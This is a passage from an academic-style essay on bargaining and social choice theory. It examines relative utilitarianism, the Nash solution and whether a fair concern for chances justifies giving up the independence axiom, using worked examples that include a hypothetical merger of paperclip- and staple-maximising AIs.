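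His formal argument is stronger. With the disagreement point at 0, relative utilitarianism selects the feasible points with the largest value of

u₁/m₁ + u₂/m₂ + … + uₙ/mₙ

where mᵢ is the most that member i can get. Peitler proves that this is the only bargaining solution that satisfies six axioms:

- No benefit of randomisation: allowing lotteries never displaces an option that the solution already selected.
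- Convexity: when lotteries are available and the solution selects two points, it also selects every mixture of them.
- Pareto optimality: every selected point lies on the Pareto frontier.
- Invariance: a change in the scale of a member's utility makes no difference.
- Weak symmetry: if the problem treats the members alike, so does the set of selected points.
- Weak IIA: Nash's IIA, but only where each member's maximum stays the same.

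Weak symmetry lets the solution select a pair of unequal points that mirror each other. If the solution had to give both members equal utilities, it would select (0, 0) in a problem with only (0, 0), (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), although (0, 0) is worse for both members than either of the other points.

The three options that showed relative utilitarianism violating IIA also illustrate the proof for two members: X = (3, 5), Y = (6, 3) and Z = (8, 0). By invariance, we can divide each member's utilities by that member's maximum, 8 for the first and 5 for the second, which gives X = (0.375, 1), Y = (0.75, 0.6) and Z = (1, 0). X has the largest sum, 1.375.

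A second problem has only two efficient points, (1, 0.375) and (0.375, 1). It is symmetric between the members, so weak symmetry and Pareto optimality require the solution to select both points. If we allow lotteries, the solution must still select both, because randomising brings no benefit, and convexity adds every point on the line between them. Pareto optimality excludes everything else. Each point on the line has a sum of 1.375, and every other feasible point has a smaller sum. This enlarged problem contains X, Y and Z, and each member's maximum is the same as in the original problem. Weak IIA therefore lets us remove everything except the original options. Of these, only X is on the line, so the solution selects X. The same steps work for any other two-member problem, with its own largest sum in place of 1.375.

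The Nash solution satisfies all of these axioms except the first. The choice between the two solutions therefore depends on whether a group may gain from randomising, and anyone who values the coin toss for its own sake will reject the first axiom. For those who accept it, the theorem is useful because it gives them a specific set of weights. Peitler also characterises a version for members with unequal bargaining power, which multiplies each rescaled utility by a further weight.

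He then describes a game that an arbitrator could use without knowing anyone's utilities, provided the members know one another's. Each member proposes an option and claims how much it is worth to every member on the scale from 0 to 1. If everyone makes the same proposal, they get that option. If there are two different proposals, the members vote in turn on the one whose claimed values have the larger sum. A member who rejects it gets to choose any option with a probability equal to the value claimed for him, and otherwise there is no agreement. Rejecting is therefore worth exactly that value to him, so someone will reject an exaggerated proposal.

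In equilibrium, the members end up with an option that relative utilitarianism selects and that leaves all of them better off than no agreement would. If they are dividing one item and may propose lotteries, each therefore gets some chance of the item, though the odds could be very uneven.

### The price of rescaling

The rescaled utilities depend on which outcomes count as a member's best and worst. Peitler and Schlag show that any such rule has to give something up. They start with five demands on a group's ranking, which strengthen the conditions in Kenneth Arrow's famous impossibility theorem about voting:

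- It satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.
- It respects the strong Pareto principle.
- It takes no account of who holds which preferences.
- It ranks the options on a menu without using the members' preferences about anything outside the menu.
- It doesn't change when options drop off the menu.

No rule meets all five conditions. If there are enough possible alternatives, slightly weakening the last condition leaves only the rule that rescales utilities over the available alternatives. Weakening the fourth instead leaves only the rule that rescales them over all possible alternatives, available or not.

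An example from Pearce (2021) shows what can go wrong when we rescale each person's utilities over only the available options. Under one option, four children in a kindergarten get 1,001 toys each and a fifth dies of an illness. Under the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If we rescale over these two options, each child has a utility of 1 for the option they prefer and 0 for the other, so the extra toys win by 4 to 1. If we also include possible outcomes in which each of the other four children dies, losing a toy barely lowers their utility and the cure wins.

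Rescaling over the menu does not remove Alice and Bob's reversal either. When they choose between the two cities, Bob's maximum is 0.50 and Alice's is 0.60, and Boston beats Atlanta by 1.33 to 1.20. When they choose between the two plans with an 80 per cent chance of California, Bob's maximum is 0.90 and Alice's is 0.28, and the plan ending in Atlanta wins by 1.91 to 1.71. The Nash solution gives the same results. Relative utilitarianism satisfies the independence axiom within each menu but changes the weights between menus. Peitler permits such changes, but they weaken the case for preferring his solution to Nash's on grounds of coherence.

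The couple can avoid the reversal by rescaling over everywhere they might live, including California. Bob's maximum is then 1 and Alice's is 0.60 in both problems, so Atlanta wins both times. But if they also count Lisbon, where they have no prospect of moving and which would be worth 3 to Alice and nothing to Bob, Alice's other rescaled utilities shrink to a fifth of what they were, and Boston wins both times.

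Peitler and Schlag warn that a planner free to choose the context could justify almost any decision. They recommend using the menu for bargaining, where people look for a fair share of what is available, and the wider set for policymakers, who need to be consistent across many decisions. A long-lived composite agent resembles the policymaker. Its members would have to agree early on what counts as possible, and if they later discovered a new possibility, they would have to ignore it or change the weights.

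### Why the toss still looks attractive

Peitler thinks that people like the coin toss for reasons that are irrelevant to the arbitrator's problem. One reason is that the agents may care about the procedure. Losing a public toss can be easier to accept than seeing the item given directly to someone else, and winning feels better if the other agent had a chance too. A public toss is then better for both of them, so a rational arbitrator can prefer it. To exclude this effect, we have to imagine her tossing the coin in secret.

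Second, a toss is an obvious way to break a tie, and an arbitrator who is indifferent between the two agents can use one without violating any axiom. Finally, a toss prevents a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend, but that protection is unnecessary in a theory of how an unbiased arbitrator should decide.

We can test the second explanation by making the item worth slightly more to one agent. Suppose both agents accept a common scale on which it is worth 1 to the first and 1.01 to the second. An arbitrator who used the coin only to break ties would now give the item to the second agent. Anyone who would still toss the coin, in secret and without bias, values equal chances for their own sake, and none of Peitler's explanations covers that preference.

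Harsanyi argued in 1975 that such a preference is a mistake. He was replying to critics, including the economist Peter Diamond, who thought that independence might apply to individuals but not to societies. Harsanyi held that a society should be at least as rational as its members, and that giving moral value to artificial randomisation leads to policies hardly anyone would accept. His first point assumes that a rational society must satisfy independence, which Diamond denied. The second is a stronger objection to the Nash product, which ranks a device that destroys the item 99 times in 100 above giving the item to someone directly. It is a weaker objection to the view that fair chances are worth only a small sacrifice.

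### Two agents who want all the cake

In another example from the online debates, Alice and Bob each value every further cake as much as the last. They want to merge into one agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. The agent gives all the cake to whichever of them has the larger weight. With equal weights, it doesn't care who gets the cake, so the slightest incentive could make it take everything from one and give it to the other. No choice of weights seems to produce a reasonable merger.

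Defenders of the weighted sum reply that we are forgetting what it means to value cake this way. Suppose a fixed budget makes ten cakes for whichever of Alice and Bob is cheaper to supply, or eight for the other, and each is cheaper half the time. If they always split the budget equally, each expects 4.5 cakes. If they always spend it all on the cheaper one, each expects 5. An agent with equal weights chooses the second policy, and both Alice and Bob should welcome it, even though one of them gets nothing each time.

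People who dislike this result are probably imagining someone who values the first cake more than the tenth. Maximising the weighted sum then divides the cake without a separate requirement of fairness. If two people each have utility equal to the square root of the number of cakes they get, sharing ten cakes equally gives a total of about 4.5, while giving them all to one person gives about 3.2.

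The reply works less well if Bob always costs more to supply, because equal weights then leave him with nothing. Defenders would have the two negotiate a higher weight for him. If his weight is 1.25 times Alice's, the agent is indifferent between supplying him and supplying her, but a small change in costs would move the whole budget from one to the other. No choice of weights makes the agent prefer to split the budget, because the frontier is flat. Critch suggests altering the utilities slightly so that the frontier curves, which would leave the players only slightly worse off.

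Alice and Bob could also toss a coin before they merge, to decide whose utility the new agent will maximise. Critics object that the loser would have a strong incentive to back out, and that a pair who prefer the toss to both of its results are not maximising expected utility. The second objection treats the pair as one agent before they merge. On the weighted-sum view, they are still two agents at that stage, and neither prefers the toss to both of its results.

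### Members with different beliefs

So far, the members have agreed on every probability, but in an example from Critch they don't. A different Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each has a utility of 30 for the whole cake, 20 for half and 0 for none. They know that the robot's camera will give the cake either a red or a green tint. Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green.

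The economist Philippe Mongin showed in the 1990s that the theorem's premises cannot all hold when there are such disagreements. For example, a side bet might give Alice one unit of utility if the tint is red and take nine from her if it is green. By her own probabilities the bet is worth nothing, and it doesn't affect Bob. Both are indifferent to it, so by the Pareto principle the group must be indifferent too. If the group gives Alice any weight, it can be indifferent only if it also puts the chance of red at 90 per cent. A matching bet gives Bob nine units if the tint is red and takes one from him if it is green. By the same reasoning, the group must put the chance of red at 10 per cent, which it cannot do while also putting it at 90 per cent.

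Peitler and Schlag summarise the result as saying that a society's preferences cannot both satisfy the Pareto condition and maximise expected utility with probabilities of its own. Some economists have responded by weakening either the rationality conditions or the Pareto condition. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) reviews work in which the group holds a set of probabilities, which a weakened Pareto principle keeps within the range of its members' beliefs.

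Weakening the Pareto condition has some appeal here. Alice and Bob would both like to bet the cake on the tint, with Alice getting all of it if the tint is red and Bob if it is green, but only because they disagree about the camera. The bet produces no extra cake, and they can't both be right, so a group could reasonably refuse to defer to their agreement. However, when Alice and Bob decide whether to share a robot, each will judge the offer by their own beliefs. By those beliefs, the bet is worth 27 to each of them, while half the cake for certain is worth 20.

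Critch keeps the Pareto condition and works out what the robot must do to satisfy it. After an observation o, it should choose the action a with the largest value of

w₁P₁(o)EU₁(a | o) + w₂P₂(o)EU₂(a | o)

Here P₁(o) is the probability that the first member gave to the observation beforehand, and EU₁(a | o) is the utility that member expects from the action after the observation. The robot judges each member's prospects by that member's own beliefs, and multiplies each member's starting weight by the probability they had given to what it observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the camera shows red, Alice's utility counts nine times as much as Bob's, so she gets the whole cake. If it shows green, Bob gets the whole cake, as in the bet they both wanted to make.

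A robot with fixed weights cannot do this. If Alice has between one third and two thirds of the total weight, it always halves the cake, and outside that range it always gives the whole cake to the same person. If her weight is exactly one third or two thirds, the robot could use the tint to choose between halving the cake and giving it all to one person, but the other person would still expect no more than 20.

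To prove the general result, Critch imagines that a hidden coin, weighted by w₁ and w₂, has decided both whose beliefs about the world are correct and whose utility counts. A policy is Pareto optimal for the two members if and only if it is the best policy for a single agent that doesn't know how the coin landed. As that agent makes observations, it becomes more confident in the beliefs that predicted them better, and so gives more weight to the corresponding utility. If the members have the same beliefs, the agent learns nothing about the coin from its observations, so the weights never change and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's sum.

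The merged agent can therefore remain coherent in the strict sense, but only if its utility for a piece of cake depends on a coin that doesn't exist. The shifts in weight can also become extreme. If the robot divides a new cake every day, and Alice and Bob both think each day's tint is independent of the last, Alice's utility counts 729 times as much as Bob's after three red days. Bob accepted this in the original agreement because he expected the shifts to favour him.

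Critch assumes that the members know each other's beliefs and have already decided not to revise their own. If Bob has seen the camera working and Alice hasn't, she has reason to learn from him before betting her cake on the tint. She might even offer him some of her weight in exchange for the information.

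## The view that fairness justifies giving up independence

The example of one item and two equal claimants comes from Peter Diamond's two-page 1967 comment on Harsanyi. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, present it as a choice of policy. A government has one indivisible good and two identical citizens, A and B. It can give the good to A or toss a coin. If it counts the citizens equally, independence implies that the two policies are equally good. A defender of the axiom can point out that exactly one citizen gets the good either way. Diamond answered that the toss gives B a fair chance, while the other policy gives him none. Under the axiom, that difference cannot affect a policy's value, which depends only on where people might end up and how likely each result is.

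At least one court has taken Diamond's side. After a ship sank in 1841, a seaman named Holmes helped push passengers out of an overloaded longboat without drawing lots. The judge at his trial held that those aboard should have drawn lots, because doing so puts people with equal rights on an equal footing and guards against partiality. Peitler's explanation of why people like coin tosses accounts for the concern about partiality but not the one about equal footing, which would matter even if Holmes had been unbiased.

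People who agree with Diamond can keep Harsanyi's other premises and give up independence only for the group. They then have to say what replaces it.

### Why the parent refuses a second toss

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, posed the problem using a mother who has one treat and two children she loves equally. She doesn't mind which child gets the treat, but she strictly prefers tossing a coin to handing it directly to either of them.

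If the coin favours her daughter, her son could object that their mother preferred a toss to giving his sister the treat, so she should toss again. If that argument worked once, it would work after every toss, and she would never give the treat to either child.

The mother can reply that her son has had his chance. The children had equal claims before the toss, but afterwards the winner has the stronger claim. A rule of tossing once more if the daughter wins would give her one chance in four and her brother three in four. The Nash product is 3/16 under that rule and 1/4 under a single toss, so the mother would have rejected the rule at the start. She rejects it now for the same reason, provided she still judges the whole procedure and not just the part that remains.

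Many people don't reason like the mother. Participants in the experiment by Andreoni and colleagues often evened out the chances again after a first draw had gone against someone, which gave that person a 75 per cent chance overall. The pattern persisted with practice.

Epstein and Segal give an example in which starting afresh would upset a sensible plan. Two people must share one indivisible unit of health, worth 10 to whoever gets it, and two units of money. One unit of money is worth 2 to either person, and both together are worth 3. A group that maximises the product of expected utilities will toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. Each person's expected utility is 7, so the product is 49.

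Now suppose the first person has won the health, but nobody has handed out the money. Keeping to the plan gives utilities of 12 and 2, with a product of 24. Giving both units of money to the loser gives 10 and 3, with a product of 30. A group that looks only at what is still possible will therefore abandon its plan. If it also counts the half of the lottery that didn't happen, in which the first person would have had 2 and the second 12, the plan gives expected utilities of 7 each, with a product of 49. Switching the money changes these to 6 and 7.5, with a product of only 45.

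In effect, the group has changed its welfare function. Once the first person has won, it no longer maximises u₁u₂ but

u₁u₂ + 12u₁ + 2u₂

This gives 172 for the plan and 156 for the switch. The first person's utility gets the larger bonus because he would have done badly if the coin had landed the other way. That is consistent but uncomfortable, because the healthy person has gained influence over the money by winning the coin toss, and anyone who cares about how people actually end up will be inclined to give it to the loser.

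As *On The Independence Axiom* explains, the economist Peter Hammond showed in 1988 that an agent must satisfy independence if it always carries out its plans and always ignores what can no longer happen. The mother gives up the second condition, letting what can no longer happen affect her choices. Whether that also protects her from money pumps depends on how well she can commit herself.

### A quadratic rule

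In place of independence, Epstein and Segal put two weaker conditions on the group's ranking:

- Mixture symmetry: if the group is indifferent between L and M, it is also indifferent between pL + (1 − p)M and (1 − p)L + pM.
- Randomisation preference: if the group is indifferent between L and M, but one member strictly prefers L and another strictly prefers M, the group strictly prefers an even toss between L and M to either.

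Chew, Epstein and Segal proposed mixture symmetry for the theory of choice under risk in general, in *Mixture Symmetry and Quadratic Utility* (1991). In Diamond's example, it implies that a coin loaded two to one in favour of A is as good as a coin loaded two to one in favour of B. This seems hard to deny, because a group that is indifferent between L and M has judged that the members' competing claims balance, and preferring one loaded coin would contradict that judgement. Independence implies mixture symmetry but is stronger, because it makes every such coin exactly as good as L or M alone.

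Epstein and Segal assume that the members maximize expected utility and that the group's preferences satisfy strong Pareto and continuity. They prove that the two conditions then hold if and only if the group ranks lotteries by a quadratic function of the members' expected utilities. The function must also increase in each member's utility and give an even mixture of two equally good combinations of utilities a higher value than either one.

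We can see why a quadratic function fits by raising the probability of M from 0 to 1 in a lottery between L and M. The members' expected utilities change linearly, so the group's score traces a parabola. If L and M score the same, the parabola is symmetric about the even toss, which is mixture symmetry. If it also opens downwards, it peaks there.

The Nash product for two members is a quadratic function, so it belongs to this family as long as both members gain from every option. With three members it is cubic and no longer belongs. For example, gains of (4, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2) both have a product of 4, but the lottery between them that maximizes the product gives the first option a probability of 4/9. Anyone who thinks equally good options should get equal probability therefore has a reason to prefer a quadratic rule to the Nash product in larger groups.

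For two members, Epstein and Segal's simplest symmetric rule is

W = λ(u₁² + u₂²) + 2u₁u₂

where u₁ and u₂ are expected utilities and λ is at least 0 and less than 1. At λ = 0 the rule ranks options by the Nash product. If λ were 1, W would be the square of the total, and the group would rank options as utilitarians do.

In the earlier example of a single item worth 1 to whoever gets it, giving the item directly to either agent scores 0.5 when λ is 1/2. A fair toss gives each agent an expected utility of 1/2 and scores 0.75. A group using this rule will therefore accept a small risk of destroying the item in order to hold the toss. If the toss destroys the item with probability c, it scores 0.75(1 − c)², which falls below 0.5 once c passes about 18 per cent. At λ = 0.9 the limit is under 3 per cent.

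This largely answers the objection to the general view from Peitler's destructive device, because a person can value fair chances without using the Nash product. But unlike Nash's rule, the milder rule requires the group to compare how well off its members are. With λ above 0, multiplying one member's utilities by ten changes the ranking, so the group must be able to say that one member is, for instance, twice as well off as another.

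Another of Harsanyi's objections applies to any rule that values lotteries. Nature already distributes talents and health by a kind of lottery at birth, and he asked why one run by officials should be any fairer. Using genetic engineering to reassign people's genes at random would follow the same logic as Diamond's toss, and few would want it. Epstein and Segal answer that their rule calls for a toss only when the group is indifferent between the options, taking into account the chances people have already had. After a natural lottery, a second one can make things worse, as it would in the mother's case.

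Their answer works only if we know when to start counting, but they leave open both the starting date and the initial weights, and the verdict can depend on both. The mother's children have equal claims to the treat if she counts from this morning, but they may not if she counts from last week, when her son lost a toss for a different treat.

### How little fairness it takes

Diamond's example relies on an exact tie between two people. Fudenberg and Levine (2012), in *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, show that the conflict between fairness and independence can arise without a tie or an impartial planner. They consider one person's complete ranking of pairs of payments, one to herself and one to someone else, and of fair coin tosses between such pairs. They apply independence only to fair tosses. If she finds one pair at least as good as another, she must also find a toss between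 the first pair and any third pair at least as good as a toss between the second pair and that same third pair.

Their fairness condition requires only one reversal somewhere in her ranking. Suppose she finds 8 for herself and 5 for the other person at least as good as 7 each. She then faces a coin toss that pays her 1,000 and the other person nothing on heads, and she chooses the payoffs on tails. She now strictly prefers 7 each on tails to 8 and 5, because heads already favours her so heavily.

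In general, there must be some sacrifice that she would not make when choosing between two sure results, but would make on tails if heads gave a result better for her and worse for the other person than either of those two. Fudenberg and Levine call this ex ante fairness "for you". In the mirror condition, which they call ex ante fairness "for me", she takes an advantage on tails that she would otherwise decline, because she does badly on heads. Either condition directly contradicts independence.

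The proof is trivial, but the result applies widely because its premise is so weak. Fudenberg and Levine apply it to five leading economic models of fairness, all written for choices without risk. If economists extend any of these models to lotteries by taking expected utilities, as some had done without comment, the people in the model do not care about fair chances. The reversal has the same source as Alice and Bob's preference for Atlanta after a likely move to California.

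### Valuing both chances and results

A rule based only on expected utilities gives no weight to ex post fairness. Suppose one fair coin toss decides which of two members gets a single prize, and another decides whether both get a prize or neither does. Each member's expected utility is the same in both cases, so the rule must rank the two tosses equally, as Harsanyi's sum does, even though only the second leaves the members equal.

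Saito proposes a formula that counts both kinds of fairness. It starts with a function U that scores a division of payoffs and penalises inequality. The value of a lottery L is then

V(L) = δ·U(expected shares) + (1 − δ)·(expected value of U over the final shares)

The weight δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much fair chances count relative to fair results.

Saito's main version describes someone who is partly selfish, like the brother who finds the Super Bowl ticket. His U is his own payoff, minus α times any amount by which his brother is ahead, minus β times any amount by which his brother is behind, so α measures envy and β measures guilt. Economists who use such models often set α at 1 and β at 0.6 for part of the population. If the ticket is worth 1, keeping it in secret scores 0.4 and giving it away scores −1. A coin toss gives each brother an expected share of 1/2, which scores 0.5,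 while the scores of its two outcomes average −0.3. The value of the toss is therefore 0.8δ − 0.3, and the brother will toss the coin only if δ is at least 0.875.

This condition is demanding, since nearly all of his concern for equality has to be about chances. Yet some people seem to meet it. In an experiment that Saito cites, each of 60 people could take one euro, give it to the Red Cross, or let an even lottery decide, and a quarter chose the lottery.

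Saito derives the formula from five axioms, two of which replace independence. Under the first, mixing each of two lotteries with the same perfectly equal outcome, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. The rationale is that an equal outcome cannot change who is ahead. Under the second, a lottery is at least as good as another overall if it is at least as good in both its expected shares and its final shares.

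The formula also works with other scoring functions. One that suits an impartial arbitrator adds half the total payoff to half the smallest payoff. The table compares it, with δ set to 1/2, to three other rules. Each prize is worth 1.

| Rule | One member gets the prize | Toss for one prize | Toss: both or neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of expected utilities | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Epstein and Segal, λ = 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
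| Expected value of the product | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Saito, impartial version | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.75 |

Only the last rule prefers the toss to giving the prize directly and also prefers equal results to unequal ones. Fudenberg and Levine's second theorem explains what it had to give up. They prove that no transitive ranking can meet three conditions together:

- Ex post fairness: for at least one pair of payoffs for each person, she prefers a toss in which the two do well or badly together to one in which one does well when the other does badly.
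- Correlation invariance: her preferences about her own payoffs, with the other person's held fixed, don't change if the other person's heads and tails payoffs swap.
- State independence: exchanging everything that happens on heads with everything that happens on tails makes no difference.

If the other person wins on tails, ex post fairness implies that she would also rather win on tails than on heads, so that they win together. If his payoffs are then swapped so that he wins on heads, correlation invariance implies that she must still prefer to win on tails, even though he now loses when she wins. Under state independence, it doesn't matter which side of the coin is which, so she now prefers opposite fortunes to shared ones, which contradicts her original preference.

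Saito's formula drops correlation invariance. A composite agent that uses it no longer ranks lotteries by its members' expected utilities alone, so it conflicts with the Pareto principle as well as independence. If the prizes are the members' utilities, the impartial version of the formula gives 0.675 to a 45 per cent chance of prizes for both members and a 55 per cent chance of prizes for neither. It gives 0.625 to a coin toss between them for a single prize, although both prefer the toss because it gives each a 50 per cent chance. A group that wants only fair chances can keep the Pareto principle and give up independence, but one that also wants fair results will sometimes choose an option that every member likes less.

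### Geometric rationality

The online defence of Alice and Bob comes with a general definition. It calls an agent geometrically rational if we can represent its ranking by some set of utility functions, each with values in a fixed interval and a probability attached. The agent works out the expected utility of a lottery under each function in the ordinary way. It then combines the results with a geometric mean, using the probabilities as weights:

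G(L) = EU₁(L)^w₁ × EU₂(L)^w₂ × … × EUₙ(L)^wₙ

The weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1. With two equal weights, G is the square root of the product of the two expected utilities, so it ranks lotteries as the Nash product does when the disagreement point is zero. If one function has all the weight, G is that function's expected utility. Expected-utility maximisers are therefore a special case of geometrically rational agents.

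When two members want one item, each member's weight equals its chance of getting the item. If the first member has weight w and gets the item with probability q, the score is q^w × (1 − q)^(1 − w), which is highest when q = w. A member with 70 per cent of the weight therefore gets a 70 per cent chance, whereas a weighted sum with the same weights would give that member the item every time.

The agent averages arithmetically over outcomes but geometrically over utility functions. This difference matters because an agent that also took a geometric mean over outcomes would maximise the expected logarithm of utility, which satisfies independence wherever the logarithm is defined. Gamblers who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth also satisfy independence, and they never strictly prefer a lottery to all its possible results.

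The definition doesn't specify where each utility function has its zero, which can decide the outcome. If we add 0.5 to all of Bob's utilities, his own choices stay the same, but the couple's product is now higher for Atlanta than for Boston, even without California. Nash set the zeros at the disagreement point, the outcome if the parties fail to reach a deal. A couple using the definition also have to set the zeros, and they may have different views about what would happen without a deal.

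On this view, Alice and Bob's concern for fairness is "non-local", meaning that what they should do in one world depends on what happens in others. When they learn that the job in California has fallen through, they still go to Atlanta, because Bob's wishes were so well satisfied in the other possible worlds, where the offer arrived. They might choose Atlanta even if they had never discussed a fallback, because they can ask what they would have agreed to if they had thought about it in time, and do that.

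One objection is that Bob lives in only one of these worlds. Once the offer has fallen through, he wants to live in Boston, and he gains nothing from a California he will never see. The reply is that the couple, not Bob, prefers Atlanta. The mother gives her son the same reply, but everyone in their case had agreed to a toss, and the couple has no such agreement. If the couple may also appeal to agreements they never made, they need a way to decide which other worlds count, and the definition doesn't supply one.

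Critics also point out that Alice and Bob could do better with insurance. Bob could promise to compensate Alice if they end up in Boston, and with the right payment both might prefer that to Atlanta. The couple's defender accepts that if utility could be transferred between them at a fixed rate, they should maximise the sum at that rate and compensate each other afterwards. But the example assumes that no payment could make up for living in the wrong city. As with the single item, the case for giving up independence is strongest when the benefit can't be divided and the person who misses out can't be compensated.

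### Two AIs that each need most of the universe

In an older example from the same debates, two AI systems consider merging. One wants paperclips and the other wants staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe becomes its favourite object, and 0 otherwise. They cannot both succeed, and dividing the universe equally would give both a utility of 0. But they still have a reason to cooperate, because a war could ruin both their chances.

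Suppose a paperclip AI and a staple AI each have a 30 per cent chance of winning a war, and that otherwise neither gets what it wants. If they merge, the new agent could try to fill 60 per cent of the universe with paperclips, with a 99 per cent chance of success, or with staples, with a 98 per cent chance. An agent that maximises the sum of their utilities will always choose paperclips. The staple AI can foresee this, so it will prefer to fight.

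Changing the weights doesn't help. If the staple AI's weight is more than 99/98 times the paperclip AI's, the new agent always makes staples, and the paperclip AI refuses. At exactly 99/98 the new agent is indifferent, so its utility function gives it no reason to toss a coin. But a fair coin would give the paperclip AI a 49.5 per cent chance and the staple AI a 49 per cent chance, and both would accept. So the example appears to show that two rational agents may be willing to merge only into an agent that breaks the independence axiom.

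It shows less about fairness. Each AI only has to do better than it would in a war, so both would accept any weighted coin that gave the staple AI between about a 31 and a 69 per cent chance of winning. They need a lottery, but the odds don't have to be equal. They might not even need a lottery if neither knew beforehand which object would be easier to make. Each could then accept a merger that maximised the plain sum of their utilities, as Alice and Bob could when the cost of supplying them with cake varied. The problem arises only when the AIs know in advance which of them is more likely to win.

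The standard reply is that the AIs should hand over their power, toss a coin they both trust, and build a successor that maximises the winner's utility function. The successor satisfies independence, and each AI gets its chance.

This reply implies that no weighted sum of the two goals is fair by itself. Any fairness in the agreement comes from the coin toss, because the successor ignores the loser from then on. That may be acceptable for a single decision about the universe, but a married couple or a firm faces new disputes all the time. If they toss a coin for each one, their choices over the years will show the strict preference for tosses that independence forbids, and if they toss only once, one member decides everything afterwards.

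If the AIs toss the coin before giving up their power, the loser can still go to war. If they give up their power first, whatever holds it until the coin lands must go through with the toss. An agent that maximised the sum would instead make paperclips straight away, because that has a total of 0.99 and the toss has an expected total of 0.985. The AIs would have to entrust their power to an agent that prefers the toss to either of its results, or to a device that carries out the toss without having preferences.

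## The view that fairness belongs in the description of outcomes

An arbitrator who prefers a coin toss to giving the item directly to either agent breaks the independence axiom only if the toss and the direct gifts have the same possible results. We have assumed that they do, since one agent gets the item in every case. But "she gets it after a fair toss" and "she gets it because the arbitrator picked her" may be different results, and an expected-utility maximiser can rank one above the other. The arbitrator can then prefer the toss to both direct gifts without breaking the axiom, because the toss is no longer better than every result it can lead to.

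Suppose the item is worth 1 to whoever gets it, and missing out without having had a chance is a harm of 0.2. Giving the item directly to either agent then produces a total of 0.8, while a fair coin toss produces a total of 1 whoever wins. An arbitrator who adds up utilities will therefore toss the coin, and will accept a risk of up to 20 per cent that tossing it destroys the item.

### Broome's version

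John Broome is the best-known defender of this view. In *Selecting people randomly*, Broome (1984) asks when fairness requires choosing randomly between candidates for a scarce good, and argues that a utilitarian approach is inadequate. In his theory, fairness means treating equal claims equally. *Treating Broome Fairly* illustrates this with a good that can go either to one person or to two others, when all three have equal claims. Either choice treats equal claims unequally, so the only fair option is to withhold the good from everyone.

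With a single item, a toss avoids that waste, and the loser has less to complain about than someone who never had a chance. How much someone has to complain about doesn't depend on their feelings, so this holds even for the secret tosses that Peitler uses to set feelings aside.

Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991) includes such differences in the outcomes. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, describe this as a common reply to Diamond. We already distinguish getting something honestly from getting it dishonestly, so we can also distinguish getting it by a fair procedure from getting it by an unfair one. If unfair treatment makes a person worse off, it lowers their utility, and a preference for the toss is then formally consistent even with utilitarianism.

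### What would have happened otherwise

Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, think that if we label one outcome fair and another unfair, we also have to explain why. They answer that the value of what happens can depend on what would otherwise have happened. Stefánsson (2015), in *Fair Chance and Modal Consequentialism*, calls this view modal consequentialism.

In their example, a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally. A coin lands heads and Bob gets the kidney. Ann might have got it on tails, or Bob might have got it either way. The same things actually happen in both cases, but someone who cares about fair chances will prefer the case where Ann had a chance.

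Let (Bob, Ann) mean that Bob gets the kidney and Ann would have got it if the coin had landed the other way. If Des measures how desirable something is, then

Des(toss) = ½ Des(Bob, Ann) + ½ Des(Ann, Bob)

If the hospital doesn't mind which patient gets the kidney, the two terms are equal, and the toss is exactly as good as each of its results. Giving the kidney to Bob whatever happens has the value Des(Bob, Bob). The hospital prefers the toss to this if Des(Bob, Bob) is lower than Des(Bob, Ann).

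The same idea covers Allais's choices. Winning nothing is worse for someone who could have had £2,400 for certain than for someone who would probably have won nothing anyway. Broome has to add regret to the outcomes in Allais's case and fairness in the other, while Bradley and Stefánsson explain both with one kind of preference. They admit that their explanation is partial, because they don't say why things that never happened should matter morally.

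The economist Paul Samuelson thought that outcomes that don't occur shouldn't matter. In 1952 he defended a version of independence by arguing that a coin cannot land both heads and tails, so what we would get on tails should not "contaminate" a choice about heads. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that this conflates the assumption that only actual events matter with the assumption that the value of what would happen on heads doesn't depend on what would happen on tails. Someone can care about things that never happen without violating independence. For example, they could place the same value on Ann's getting the kidney on tails whether or not the coin lands tails and whatever would happen on heads.

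Unlike Broome, Bradley and Stefánsson don't try to save the independence axiom. They use the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's theory, in which the value of a prospect is the average value of the ways it could come true, weighted by how probable each way is if the prospect does come true. One of the theory's main conditions, averaging, implies that a prospect is never better than the best way it could come true. The hospital's preference satisfies this condition, because the toss is exactly as good as each of its fully described results. The preference still violates independence, and they conclude that rational agents need not maximise expected utility.

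They also argue that expected utility theory, as they formulate it, restricts beliefs too much. It implies that knowing what would happen if we took one action can't help us predict what would happen if we took another. Suppose a prize is in one of two boxes. If we learn that we would win by opening the left box, we can infer that we would lose by opening the right one, but the theory rules out this inference.

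### A utility function that includes the job offer

In the online debate about Alice and Bob, one critic proposed keeping the independence axiom by letting the couple's utility for a city depend on whether Bob's job offer came. They would use Bob's utilities if it did and Alice's if it didn't.

In the earlier illustrative numbers, California after an offer is worth 1. Without an offer, Atlanta is worth 0.60 and Boston 0.20. If the chance of an offer is 80 per cent, the plan ending in Atlanta is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.92, and the plan ending in Boston is worth 0.84. The couple choose Atlanta as their fallback, as they do under the Nash solution, but here they maximise the expected value of a single function. The critic thought this more natural than letting preferences depend on probabilities, because people care about events.

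But a couple who never had any prospect of California also have no offer, so this function would send them to Atlanta, while the Nash solution sends them to Boston. We could fix this by treating "the offer fell through" and "an offer was never possible" as different facts.

Even then, the function cannot reproduce the couple's choices. Let U(C) be their utility for California, and let U(A) and U(B) be their utilities for Atlanta and Boston after an offer has fallen through. If the offer has probability p, the two plans are worth

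pU(C) + (1 − p)U(A) and pU(C) + (1 − p)U(B)

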